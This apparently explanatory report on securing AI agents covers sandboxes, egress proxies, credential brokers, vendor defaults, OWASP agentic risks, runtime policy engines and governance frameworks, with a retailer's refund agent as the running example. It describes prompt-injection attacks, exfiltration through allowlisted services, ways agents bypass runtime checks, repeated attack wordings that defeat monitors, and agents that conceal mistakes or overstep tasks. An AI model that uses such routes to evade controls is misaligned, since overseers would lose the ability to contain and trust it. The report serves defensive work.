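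Some files inside the working folder also need protection. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual for its coding agent Codex, lists the project's version history and the agent's settings as read-only by default. Claude Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. A read-only copy of the week's complaints is enough for the retailer's analysis script.

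#### Egress control

Egress control limits the network destinations that a sandboxed program may contact. Blocking every destination is simplest, but a coding agent often has to download packages. Deployers therefore send all traffic through a proxy, a program that checks each request against an allowlist of permitted destinations. In Codex's optional proxy, the allowlist is empty until the user adds to it, and blocking a domain overrides any permission for it. OpenAI cautions that its check on domain names reduces one kind of attack without eliminating it, and recommends that deployers who face that threat add a control lower in the network.

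When the firewall around GitHub's Copilot cloud agent blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the proposed code change, showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A reviewer can then ask, for example, why the agent tried to contact an unknown server during a routine bug fix.

AWS's Code Interpreter, a service for running code that agents write, has a network setting named "Sandbox". AWS's *Resource management* explains that code in this mode can still reach Amazon S3, the company's file-storage service. The setting's name could easily mislead a deployer into thinking that the code is offline.

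#### Credentials

Code cannot steal a password that is not in the sandbox. To arrange this, a deployer can place a credential proxy, also known as a broker, outside it. Suppose the retailer's script needs this week's complaints from a database:

1. The script sends its request to the proxy without the database password.
2. The proxy checks that the destination and, ideally, the operation are permitted.
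3. The proxy adds the password and forwards the request.
4. The database's answer comes back to the script, and the password stays outside.

In Claude Code's web version, the agent accesses code repositories through a proxy, using a limited credential that works only with that proxy. Before adding the real credential, the proxy checks, among other things, that the agent is sending its changes to the agreed branch of the project. Cundric, an engineer at Browser Use, which runs web-browsing agents, describes a stricter design in which millions of agents run in microVMs without credentials, and every outbound call passes through a central service that holds the credentials.

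OpenAI also recommends brokers, but its *Sandbox security* warns that one restricted key, which connects the environment to OpenAI's service, can still be read from inside it. A proxy also doesn't prevent misuse of the access it provides. If it adds the retailer's credentials to every refund request it receives, an injected script can issue refunds without learning the password.

#### Time and spending limits

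A faulty script may run forever, so most services eventually stop it. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, a session in AgentCore Runtime, the company's service for hosting agents, stops by default after 15 idle minutes or eight hours in total. A new request can restart it for up to another eight hours. If the retailer allowed 50 sessions at once and a fault kept them all busy, they would use 400 machine-hours before reaching the eight-hour limit, and a harness stuck in a loop could then start them again.

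The retailer therefore needs a cap on the number of sessions too. Microsoft's *Dynamic Sessions and Sandboxes* lists one among Azure's settings, while AWS leaves per-user limits to the customer's own software. Neither cap limits the model supplier's bill, which depends on how much text the model processes. The retailer has to set a separate budget for that, either with the supplier or in the harness.

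#### Snapshots and deletion

A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox's disk and memory. It lets a provider suspend an agent that is waiting for a person and resume it later, so the customer pays less for idle machines. But it also preserves any injected instruction that has reached the agent's working files, which will still be there when the agent resumes. Anthropic expects this risk to grow as agents keep more material between sessions.

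Deleting the sandbox after use removes such leftovers and keeps one customer's data away from the next customer. AWS destroys the microVM and wipes its memory at the end of every session, but files survive if the AWS customer has set up persistent storage for them. Deletion cannot recall anything that has already left the sandbox. It can also destroy evidence, so the retailer should store its logs elsewhere.

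### The vendors' designs and defaults

The table compares the main products as their makers document them. GitHub belongs to Microsoft.

| Product | Isolation | Outbound network by default | Files and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code on a user's computer | Process limits | Blocked inside the sandbox; the user can approve a new domain | Writes only in the working folder |
| Anthropic, Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Allowlist | Only folders the user shares; credentials stay outside |
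| OpenAI, Codex on a user's computer | Process limits | Off | Writes only in the working folder, with some paths protected |
| OpenAI, Codex cloud | Managed container | Off once the agent starts work | OpenAI removes configured secrets before the agent starts |
| Google, GKE Agent Sandbox | gVisor, with other types supported | Denied | The customer decides in a template |
| Microsoft, Azure dynamic sessions | Hyper-V virtual machine | The customer decides | Use of the customer's cloud identity is off |
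| GitHub, Copilot cloud agent | Temporary environment in GitHub's cloud | Allowlist that includes package sources | Read-only access to the project; limits on where it can submit changes |
| AWS, AgentCore Runtime | MicroVM for each session | The customer sets the rules | Code inside can read the credentials of the role that the customer assigns |

Anthropic and OpenAI sell finished agents, so their defaults protect even users who never open the settings, as long as the sandbox is on. OpenAI's Codex uses its sandbox by default. When Anthropic launched the Claude Code sandbox in October 2025, users had to turn it on with a command. Google, Microsoft and AWS mainly sell parts that deployers use to build their own agents, and they leave more of the decisions to the customer. Google denies network access by default, which is safer for deployers who have little time to configure a sandbox. Customers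 can add permitted destinations to the template that Google Cloud uses to create each sandbox.

Microsoft and AWS differ most clearly over credentials. In Azure, Microsoft disables a session's access to the customer's cloud identity by default because of the security implications. In AgentCore Runtime, any code in the microVM can obtain the credentials of its assigned role, so AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* tells customers to keep that role's permissions narrow. If the retailer gave the role access to the whole customer database, the microVM's isolation would do little to protect that data.

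AWS also does not check which user belongs to which session. If a bug in the retailer's software sent two customers to the same session, the second might see the first one's order even though the microVM was working correctly. AWS makes the companies that use its service responsible for matching users to sessions, preventing prompt injection and securing the agent's own code. It suggests placing a gateway in front of the agent to check requests, but warns that the gateway offers no protection if callers can bypass it.

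Large organisations also need to stop individual users from loosening the settings. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April that administrators could control the firewall for all of an organisation's projects at once, although each project still uses its own settings by default. OpenAI (2026) describes a stricter policy for its own staff, who cannot override the requirements that administrators set. The policy keeps Codex inside the sandbox, allows expected domains, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

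Calling an agent "sandboxed" can be misleading when only part of it runs inside the sandbox. Claude Cowork originally ran the whole agent in its virtual machine, but any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the loop that drives the model outside and kept code execution inside. It also moved out the local servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. Anthropic considers the security effect of moving the loop minimal, since the virtual machine still confines the code. But a tool that runs outside has whatever access the user or administrator gives it, so a deployer has to review each one separately.

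Isolation also makes monitoring harder. Companies often install security software to detect suspicious activity on employees' computers, but it cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, though Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Almost everything known about these designs comes from the companies that sell them. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) complained in May that makers of sandboxes rarely document them well enough for anyone to judge how far to trust them, though he praised Anthropic's account as an exception. Use of Google's sandboxes grew more than 16-fold in under five months, by Royal and Hockin's count, but that growth shows demand and is little evidence of how well the sandboxes contain agents.

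### How far approval prompts fell

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. It did not say how many users this covered, over what period, or how it made the comparison. Its engineers may also be unusual users, since they know the tool well and could have arranged their projects to suit it.

Haugland gives a smaller figure for Cursor, where sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. About a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox at the time. If users chose when to turn the sandbox on, they may have used it for different kinds of work, which could explain part of the 40% difference. Anthropic counted prompts while Cursor counted stops, so the two percentages do not show which sandbox is better.

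OpenAI published a more detailed breakdown by Trębacz and colleagues, an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Under the older arrangement, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Instead, a second AI agent reviewed them, approving 713 and refusing seven. Codex found a safer route in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

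In that snapshot, interruptions fell from 720 to three, a 240-fold drop. OpenAI rounds this to about 200-fold for Codex sessions in general. The sandbox was in place before and after, so the whole reduction came from the automated reviewer. In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer refused 99.3% of actions that resulted from certain kinds of prompt injection, but only 90.3% of actions in which the agent overstepped its task in a harmful way.

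Companies reduced approval requests in large part so that people would examine the remaining ones more carefully, but none of these figures measures whether they do. Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users may shift their attention to watching the agent work. They let it proceed without approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. This supervision depends on noticing a problem in time, and it becomes harder when several agents run at once.

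### The retailer's script, refunds and uploads

Suppose the retailer now runs its weekly analysis in a microVM. The harness copies in 1,200 complaints without names or addresses, blocks network access, limits the run to ten minutes and deletes the microVM afterwards. If a bug makes the agent's script loop forever, the time limit stops it. If a bug makes the script delete every file it can find, the retailer loses only its copy of the complaints. If an injected instruction makes the script search for the customer list and send it to a stranger, the attempt fails because the list isn't in the microVM and the network is blocked.

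If the script counts some complaints twice, the sandbox will not detect the error, and the retailer might withdraw a good mug from sale. The harness also passes the script's output back to the model, so an instruction injected into a complaint could reach the agent as part of the result. The retailer can reduce this risk by accepting only product codes and numbers from the script.

The sandbox does not, however, restrict the refund tool, which has to act on real accounts. Giving the agent fewer tools does not solve this if its job requires issuing refunds.

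*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) describes a system that limits which tools an agent has for each type of task and checks every tool call before it runs. In the paper's own tests, the system blocked every attempt to run system commands. It was also tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material that the agent reads. Across all the tasks, the controls reduced the attacks' success rate only from 90.3% to 88.9%. In the banking tasks, the rate stayed at 92.4%.

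The researchers explain that the attack acts on the model's reasoning through text that tools return, whereas their system governs the calls that follow. In banking, another likely reason is that the agent has a legitimate need to make payments, so an attacker can use the same tool as the customer. The experiment covered one model and one style of attack, and it tested tool controls rather than a container or microVM. Still, a control that checks only whether the agent may use the payment tool cannot distinguish proper payments from improper ones.

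Letting scripts call the refund service directly increases the risk, because a script can issue in seconds refunds that would take much longer through conversation. If the only limit is $50 per refund, a loop of 200 requests could pay out $10,000 before anyone checked. The analysis script doesn't need the refund service, so the retailer should leave that service off the allowlist. The retailer should also set a daily limit in the service itself, which would still apply if someone later changed the allowlist.

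Suppose the retailer wants the agent to post its weekly chart to an online file-sharing service and adds that service to the allowlist. An injected instruction could then make the script upload data to an attacker's account on the same service, and the proxy would allow it because the destination is permitted. A researcher outside Anthropic reported a similar leak in Claude Cowork. The sandbox had worked as designed, and the data had left through an address that the product needed. Anthropic now describes each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it permits everything a program can do at that address. The company's remedy was a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credential. The retailer could likewise permit uploads only to its own account, but keeping customers' personal details out of the sandbox would be safer still.

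Isolation is therefore most useful against harm that requires the agent's code to reach something it does not need, such as other files on the computer, stored passwords, unknown servers, another customer's session or unlimited computing time. It can contain such harm whether the cause is a bug, an attacker or a model that oversteps its task. When the harm comes through access the agent does need, the retailer has to rely on narrower permissions, such as a refund tool that checks who owns the order and a proxy that allows uploads to one account only. Some harmful actions will satisfy every such rule, such as a reply to the right customer that contains a false promise, or a refund within the limit that rewards a fraud. Employee approval could catch some of these, but the retailer should save it for large or irreversible actions, because staff who must approve every $18 refund will soon tire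 of reading the requests.

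## Industry frameworks and checks on each action, late 2025 to autumn 2026

A sandbox does not determine how an agent should use the access its job requires, such as the retailer's refund tool. From late 2025, security groups and technology companies published voluntary frameworks to help deployers decide how much access and independence to give an agent, and which controls to apply. Researchers were also working on runtime control, in which software checks each action before or as it takes effect. The frameworks draw on wide professional experience, but there is less evidence for runtime control, and some of the most detailed proposals have no test results.

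### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP is a non-profit community best known for its lists of common security flaws in web applications. On 9 December, it released a Top 10 for agents, which more than 100 researchers and practitioners worked on (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the ten risks, and the table applies them to the retailer.

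| Risk | What it could look like at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A gift note tells the agent to refund a stranger, and it does |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses its permitted refund tool twenty times on one order |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent looks up orders with a manager's login |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool connected through MCP has a hidden instruction in its description |
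| Unexpected code execution | Text from a complaint ends up in the analysis script and runs as a command |
| Memory and context poisoning | A customer plants a false refund policy in the agent's long-term memory |
| Insecure communication between agents | A forged message from the warehouse's agent confirms a return that never arrived |
| Cascading failures | A wrong complaint count leads a purchasing agent to cancel good stock |
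| Exploitation of human trust | A fluent, false explanation persuades an employee to approve a large refund |
| Rogue agents | The agent conceals a mistaken refund and carries on |

One attack can involve several of these risks. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a chain in which a hijacked goal leads to tool misuse, then to cascading failures, and finally to people trusting the result too much. The list is therefore most useful for checking whether a deployer has overlooked a risk.

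Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the risks are not theoretical. They name an incident for six of the ten, including EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an office assistant leak data. They describe privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and the exploitation of trust without naming an incident, so a retailer with a single agent could reasonably give communication between agents a lower priority.

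OWASP's main principle is "least agency", which TechRepublic explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege would limit the refund tool to the current customer's orders. Least agency also means asking whether the agent needs to decide refunds at all. If the retailer's policy is to pay every claim under $10, an ordinary web form can do that, and a persuasive message can't change what the form does.

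In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of its older Top 10, which covers all applications built on language models. This time the project compared its experts' rankings with thousands of real incidents. "Excessive agency", meaning too many tools, too many permissions or too much independence, rose from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a firm that sells security for agents, said that the experts' rankings and the incident data matched most clearly on this risk. Bargury has a commercial interest in that finding, but a ranking checked against incidents is still better evidence than a poll of experts. OWASP also took over the Agent Control Standard, a donated specification, and intends to use it to extend its advice towards runtime enforcement.

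### Classifying the retailer's agent

OWASP's list does not tell a deployer how strictly to control a particular agent. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from November 2025, sorts agents by two properties. AWS uses "agency" for roughly what Singapore's framework calls action-space, and "autonomy" for how far the agent acts without a person. It defines four scopes:

- **Scope 1:** the agent can only read, and follows fixed steps.
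- **Scope 2:** the agent can make changes, but a person approves each one.
- **Scope 3:** a person starts the task, and the agent finishes it without further approval.
- **Scope 4:** the agent starts its own tasks when it detects certain conditions.

Most of the difficulty is at the boundary between scopes 2 and 3. AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI* places a system in scope 3 or higher if it can change anything without a person approving that specific action. The retailer's agent pays $18 for a broken mug without asking anyone, so it is in scope 3.

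AWS then lists controls for each scope under six headings: identity, data and memory, logging, controls on the agent and model, boundaries, and orchestration. In scope 3, the retailer would give the agent its own identity and have it act on behalf of one named customer at a time. Extra permissions would expire after use. The retailer would also need an automatic way to stop a runaway process, and a record of normal refund behaviour so that it could notice an unusual day.

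AWS separates records of what the agent did from records of why it did it. A payment log shows that the agent refunded order 5120 at 14:03. To find out whether a gift note prompted the refund, an investigator also needs the text the model received and the steps it took before the payment. AWS also recommends expiry dates for the agent's memory and a separate memory for each session, so that text planted by one customer cannot influence the next customer's case.

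If an employee had to approve every refund, the agent would drop to scope 2 and the approval process would need protection. AWS suggests multi-factor login for approvers, signed decisions and approvals that expire. It also points out that at higher scopes, people approve fewer actions but spend more time auditing and maintaining the controls.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* is a shorter test, aimed at prompt injection. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta advises that an agent have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, has access to sensitive systems or private data, or can change something or communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker could inject instructions that make it find private data and send it out. When a task needs all three, Meta says a person or some other reliable check should supervise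 the agent. Meta credits Willison's "lethal trifecta", an earlier warning about much the same combination.

Here are four versions of the retailer's agent under both frameworks:

| Version of the agent | AWS scope | Properties under Meta's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up orders in fixed steps and answers customers | 1 | All three, if a reply counts as external communication |
| Drafts refunds that an employee approves | 2 | All three, with supervision |
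| Issues refunds of up to $50 alone | 3 | All three, without supervision |
| Counts anonymous complaints offline when a timer starts it | 1 by its access, 4 by how it starts | Untrustworthy input only |

The frameworks differ most on the agent that only looks things up. AWS puts it in the safest scope because it changes nothing. Under Meta's rule it is a risk, because an injected instruction might make it include another customer's address in a reply. Meta's rule is the better guide here. The retailer can easily fix the problem by making the lookup tool return only the logged-in customer's orders, so that the agent has no one else's data to disclose.

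AWS says that agency and autonomy can vary independently, but each scope in its matrix pairs a level of one with the same level of the other. The complaint counter fits no scope, because it starts by itself but can change nothing outside its sandbox. An agent that hands out $5 vouchers alone is in scope 3, along with an agent that makes $5,000 transfers alone. Meta's rule does not distinguish those two either. A deployer still has to assess how large and how reversible an agent's worst action is, since neither classification covers this.

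AWS would have the retailer keep the agent as it is and add identity controls, logs, limits and monitoring, while Meta's rule would lead the retailer to redesign the agent or supervise it. If a person spent one minute approving each of 10,000 refund requests a month, supervision would take about 167 hours, roughly the work of one full-time employee.

A cheaper design splits the work into two sessions. The first reads the customer's message but has no tools, and returns only an order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. The second can see the order and issue the refund but never receives the message. An instruction in a gift note can then reach the refund tool only through those three fields, which ordinary code can check. The design doesn't stop a customer from lying about a broken mug, because the false claim still fits into the fields.

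The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, names similar levels after job ranks in its Agentic Trust Framework. An "intern" observes and reports, a "junior" recommends and waits for approval, a "senior" acts and notifies somebody, and a "principal" acts autonomously. An independent wiki page, *AWS Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, matches these levels to AWS's scopes. The retailer's agent would count as a senior if it told an employee about each refund. Telling the employee after payment would be too late to stop that refund, but it could expose a series of odd refunds within hours.

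AWS similarly advises deployers to start in scope 1 or 2 and move up as their controls mature. The advice is sensible for ordinary mistakes, since a long record of correct refunds is evidence that the agent will handle the next ordinary request correctly. It is much weaker evidence that the agent will withstand attacks, since an agent may behave perfectly for six months because nobody has yet tried prompt injection.

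### Turning advice into contract terms

No law obliges the retailer or its supplier to follow the guidance from OWASP, AWS or Meta, or the profile in which Berkeley researchers adapted NIST's framework to agents, but a contract between them can. How easily that obligation can be enforced depends on its wording. A promise that an agent "aligns with the OWASP Top 10" is hard to enforce because a supplier can respond to each risk in many ways, and the parties may later disagree about whether it did enough.

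The retailer is better off turning each recommendation into a contract term that either side can check. "Least agency" becomes a ban on the supplier adding a tool or raising the refund limit without written consent. AWS's advice on stopping a runaway agent becomes a right for the retailer to suspend refunds itself, plus a duty on the supplier to stop all the agent's activity within, say, five minutes of a request. The advice on logs becomes a duty to keep a record of every tool call for twelve months and hand the records over within two working days. The law firm Mayer Brown's recommendations, mentioned earlier, include several such terms.

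Each term also needs a consequence for breaking it. If the supplier raises the limit to $500 without consent, the contract might require it to repay everything above $50 on each mistaken refund and let the retailer leave without a penalty. A right to audit helps the retailer discover the breach. Because OWASP revises its lists, the parties should name the edition and agree who pays if a new edition requires extra work.

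Suppliers will want promises in return, and may require the retailer to keep its own tools secure, leave the ownership check switched on and provide trained staff for approvals. This is reasonable, since a supplier cannot control a tool that the retailer connects later. But the retailer should look for duties that neither side has accepted. For instance, if nobody has agreed to match users to sessions, the supplier may assume that the retailer does it.

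The retailer's managers may not notice a contract's limits until after a loss. Suppose the supplier's liability is capped at one year's fees, $12,000, and a fault causes $50,000 in bad refunds. The retailer bears the other $38,000 even if the supplier admits the breach. A small retailer may also have to accept the supplier's standard terms. A daily cap in the refund service doesn't depend on the retailer's bargaining power, and it blocks refunds above the limit before the money is paid.

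### Rules about sequences of actions

Some harm comes from combining actions that are each acceptable alone. Suppose the retailer also asks the agent to investigate late deliveries. The agent is allowed to read customer records to find addresses, and to send email to contact the courier. With those two permissions, it can also email the whole customer list to a stranger.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose policies that judge an action in the light of what came before it. They call the sequence of steps an agent has taken its execution path. Each step has a type, an input and an output. Before the agent takes its next step, software outside the agent evaluates every policy $j$ as a function:

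$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0, 1]$$

Here $A$ is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its purpose and owner. $P_i$ is the agent's path up to step $i$, $s^*$ is its proposed next action, and $\Sigma$ is a record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them has read which kind of data. The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy, from 0 (certainly acceptable) to 1 (certainly a violation).

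For the late-delivery job, the check works like this:

1. The agent asks to read 400 customer records. The policy returns 0, and the harness carries out the request.
2. The checking software, which Kaptein and colleagues call a policy engine, notes that this task has now touched customer data.
3. The agent proposes an email to an outside address.
4. The policy finds the note and returns 1, so the engine blocks the email or asks an employee.

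If the agent had proposed the same email without reading the records, the policy would have returned 0. Ordinary access control can't make this distinction because it checks only the agent's identity and the type of action proposed, not the path. In the formula's terms, it returns 0 if the agent is permitted to take that type of action and 1 otherwise. The retailer could therefore prevent the leak only by removing one of the two permissions, and the agent could then no longer do the job.

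A ban on every email after the agent reads customer data would also be unusable for customer support, where nearly all of the agent's work is reading a customer's order and then writing to that customer. The retailer would instead have to record whose data the agent has read and compare that with the recipient. Most of the effort in writing such policies probably goes into details like this one.

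#### Why an instruction is not enforcement

The retailer could instead instruct the agent in its prompt never to email customer data to outsiders. Kaptein and colleagues accept that this helps, but they argue that an instruction is part of the model's input and so can only make some paths less likely. If the model proposes the forbidden email anyway, because it misread the rule or an attacker's text outweighed it, the instruction can't stop the harness from sending it. Their framework treats access control as a crude policy but doesn't count a prompt as a policy, because a prompt never evaluates an action.

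The experiments described earlier support them, since agents in simulated organisations broke rules that they had already read. AWS similarly recommends a "security box" of fixed controls outside the agent, through which every interaction must pass. AWS says that nobody can bypass these controls by manipulating the model. That is true if the box covers every interaction, but a manipulated agent can still do anything the box permits.

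Kaptein and colleagues are also wary of checks that run inside the agent's own program, because an agent that can write code might bypass them. They treat human approval as a step that a policy can require, but the policy must still specify when to require it, what to show the approver and what the approval allows. Their example rule blocks an external action by a high-risk agent unless a human approval appears somewhere on the path. Read literally, the rule would let an employee's approval of one email to the courier also permit a later email to a stranger. The retailer should therefore tie each approval to a particular recipient and message.

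#### Combining the policies

An action may be subject to dozens of policies. Kaptein and colleagues combine their results into one score:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

They describe $v_i$ as the probability that the action violates at least one policy. That holds only if the policies are independent of one another, which they often are not. Suppose ten policies each return 0.05 for an email because its recipient is outside the company. The formula gives $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 0.40. But all ten scores reflect the same fact, so the true chance of a violation could be close to 5%, and the engine might block a harmless email. The researchers recognise that many low scores can add up to a needless block, and they recommend first running new policies in a mode that only records what they would have done.

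The engine then allows the action, pauses for a hint or an approval, or ends the task. Kaptein and colleagues want the engine to complete as much valuable work as possible while keeping the expected number of violations below a "risk budget" that the organisation chooses. They don't aim only to minimise violations, because an engine could do that by blocking every action, which would make it useless.

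For now this budget is mostly an idea. Many of the proposed policies return a yes or no, but others return a score that nobody has compared with real violation rates. One policy for outgoing data divides the sensitivity of the data the agent has touched by the highest possible sensitivity. Data rated 3 out of 5 would score 0.6, which is a reasonable warning level but does not mean a 60% chance of a violation. Calibrating the scores would require many recorded paths on which people had marked the violations, and Kaptein and colleagues say these do not yet exist at the necessary scale.

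Their paper reports no experiments. It describes a product from Kyvvu, where Kaptein and Khan work. Agents using the product call the engine before each step, which by the researchers' own standard is enforcement only if the agent cannot skip the call. They also concede that a script can hide a violation. If the agent writes a program that reads the customer list and emails it, the engine may receive only a single step, "run this script". The sandbox's network limits would have to stop that email.

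### What a 90% check does over many actions

Even a small chance of harm per action matters when an agent acts thousands of times. Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and the actions are independent. The chance of at least one harm in 1,000 actions is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. A runtime check that stops 90% of the harmful actions lowers the chance per action to 0.01%, and the chance of at least one harm falls to $1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 9.5%.

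That is a large improvement, but the chance of at least one harm still grows with the number of actions. After 10,000 actions with the check in place, it is back at 63%, so the check lets the deployer take ten times as many actions for the same risk.

Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that misreads a policy keeps issuing the same wrong refund until somebody corrects it. Suppose an agent carries out 100 batches of 1,000 actions, and 99 batches cause no harm but a fault in the other causes 100 harms. The average is still one harm per 1,000 actions.

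| How errors and the check behave | Chance of any harm per batch, without the check | Chance of any harm per batch, with the check | Average harms per batch, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| Clustered errors; the check catches each with a 90% chance | 1% | About 1% | 0.1 |
| Clustered errors; the check recognises 90% of faults and misses the rest completely | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1 |

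The average is the same in every row, but the timing of the losses differs. The retailer can budget for the small, regular losses that independent errors cause, whereas clustered errors cause none for months and then a great many at once. In the last row, a fault that gets past the check causes all 100 harms in one batch. A daily spending cap is valuable against clusters because it limits losses even when nobody has recognised the fault.

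Assuming that errors are independent understates the chance of an incident at most slightly in this example, because the chance of at least one harm in 1,000 actions can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, which is 10% with the check. The greater danger is that the 0.1% or the 90% is wrong, and attackers can make both wrong. If a check has a 90% chance of stopping each new wording of an attack, an attacker who tries 20 wordings has about an 88% chance of getting at least one through. The attacker can then reuse that wording, and the check won't stop any of those messages.

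A second check helps only to the extent that it catches harmful actions the first one misses. If two checks each catch 90% of harmful actions, 1% get past both when the checks fail independently, but the figure could stay near 10% if both are language models that tend to miss the same actions. A refund limit in code and a model that reads the customer's message are likely to fail for different reasons, so they make a better pair than two models.

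### AgentWarden's experiments on narrowing an agent's tools

Giving an agent fewer tools for each task can reduce the number of harmful actions it takes. Sidik and Rokach tested this with AgentWarden, which had weak results against injected text in the AgentDojo tests described earlier. They built it for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that gives every session 15 or more tools, including one that can run system commands, even when the user only wants a summary.

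AgentWarden uses a small model to read the user's first message and sort it into one of six task types, such as summarising or email. A "governor" then shows the agent only the tools for that type and disables the others in OpenClaw's settings. A "router" checks each tool call before OpenClaw carries it out, first against fixed rules and then, if the rules allow the call, with the same small model. A learning program uses the logs to look for the smallest set of tools the agent needs to complete each type of task.

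For summarising, the governor cut the tools from 15 to four and removed all the dangerous ones. This mostly confirms that the settings work. The more informative test gave an agent running on a DeepSeek model 500 tasks, 100 of which were attacks. The router stopped 117 of the 447 tool calls it inspected, including all 70 attempts to run system commands. About 22 of the blocked calls, roughly one in five, were harmless requests to write files that the router stopped by mistake.

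None of the 100 attacks succeeded. The model itself refused 54, more than the 38 that AgentWarden blocked, and in the other eight the agent never attempted a dangerous call. In a much smaller test, a small Qwen model refused almost nothing, and AgentWarden stopped only about three-quarters of the attacks. Deployers could take these results as a reason to use both a careful model and an outside check.

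The learning program was less successful. Sidik and Rokach scored it partly on the share of available tools that the agent used. An agent that uses one tool scores about 0.07 if it has 15 available and 1 if it has no others. The measure therefore rewards removing tools, even ones the agent might need later. In a 100-task comparison, the learned policy scored 0.227 and fixed rules scored 0.177. But in live testing, both saved versions of the policy offered only a memory-search tool for every kind of task, and AgentWarden had to detect this and return to the fixed rules.

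The main gain reported for live sessions is also hard to interpret. Sidik and Rokach compare a score of 0.557 from 20 live sessions with 0.053 from the 500 artificial tasks, and describe the improvement as both 337% and 952%. The first score is about 10.5 times the second, which matches the 952% figure, but the two scores come from different tasks. AgentWarden's small model was trained on only 273 examples, about 95% of them calls that should be blocked, and the researchers attribute the mistaken blocks to this imbalance. They estimate that a production version would need at least 2,000 to 5,000 balanced examples.

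When Sidik and Rokach connected AgentWarden to a different agent framework, DeepAgents, a component that ran commands directly on the computer bypassed it. The commands returned real files, and AgentWarden received no tool call to inspect. Sidik and Rokach recommend turning that component off and running the agent in a sandbox. The same problem could affect any runtime control, so a deployer should try to bypass a check before relying on it.

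The fixed rules are probably the useful part for the retailer. The support agent needs order lookup and refunds when it talks to customers, and the complaint data when it writes its weekly report. It doesn't need all three for either job. A short table of the tools allowed for each task would be enough to separate them, without any learning.

### AGENTSAFE and the three-pillar framework

Two other proposals cover more of an agent's life but report no results. *AGENTSAFE*, by Khan, Joyce and Habiba of IBM (2025), sets out nine components, from a register of the agent's capabilities and risks to recovery after an incident. Its most useful idea for a deployer is to respond to odd behaviour in steps, first slowing the agent's tool calls, then pausing it, then cutting it off from sensitive systems, and shutting it down only if necessary. The retailer could stop refunds while the agent continued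 to answer questions about orders.

Khan and colleagues also want deployers to promise how quickly they can stop an agent. In their hospital example, a system halts an unauthorised attempt to read patient records within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. A measurable promise is better than a vague one, but supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 consecutive successful trials. The paper's validation plan calls for 50 to 100 test scenarios. If an agent passed 100 scenarios once each, the deployer could claim a success rate of only about 97% with the same confidence. Khan and colleagues had not carried out the plan when the paper appeared, so AGENTSAFE is a proposal.

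The same is true of the framework in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, which Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) base on transparency, accountability and trustworthiness. In practice, these mean activity records, traceable decisions, and human oversight that a deployer relaxes as the agent proves reliable. They illustrate it with a customer-service email agent and state that nobody has validated the framework in production or compared it with alternatives.

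Kaptein and colleagues insist that a check on an action must always give the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce every decision. Cheng and colleagues instead combine fixed rules with judgements by a language model, which in their logs even decides when to ask for approval. Fixed rules are better for enforcing a refund limit or a list of forbidden files. They are poor at telling whether a shell command deletes temporary files or the only copy of the order history. A model's judgement could help there, but it may vary between runs, and injected text might influence it.

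Their example rules also show how easily a policy can become weaker when it is turned into code. In the table of rules, the system should block an agent from reading credential files, but the sample code for that rule lets the agent read them if a person approves. A deployer that copied the code would depend on a tired approver's attention, even though its written policy required a block.

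## Singapore's framework for agents, January to June 2026

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, launched version 1.0 of the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by her ministry, MDDI, presents it as the world's first comprehensive guide for enterprises that deploy agents. OWASP and AWS had already published advice, but it was mostly about security and, like Meta's, written mainly for the engineers who secure agents. Singapore's framework is also for the managers who decide what an agent may do and the staff who supervise it.

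The framework is voluntary, and it applies to organisations that buy agents as well as those that build them. IMDA, the agency that maintains it, groups its advice under four "dimensions":

- **Assess and bound the risks upfront:** choose suitable tasks, and limit the agent's tools, data and autonomy at the planning stage.
- **Make humans meaningfully accountable:** name the people responsible and decide which actions need their approval.
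- **Implement technical controls and processes:** build in limits, test the agent, release it gradually and monitor it.
- **Enable end-user responsibility:** tell people what the agent can do, and train the staff who work with it.

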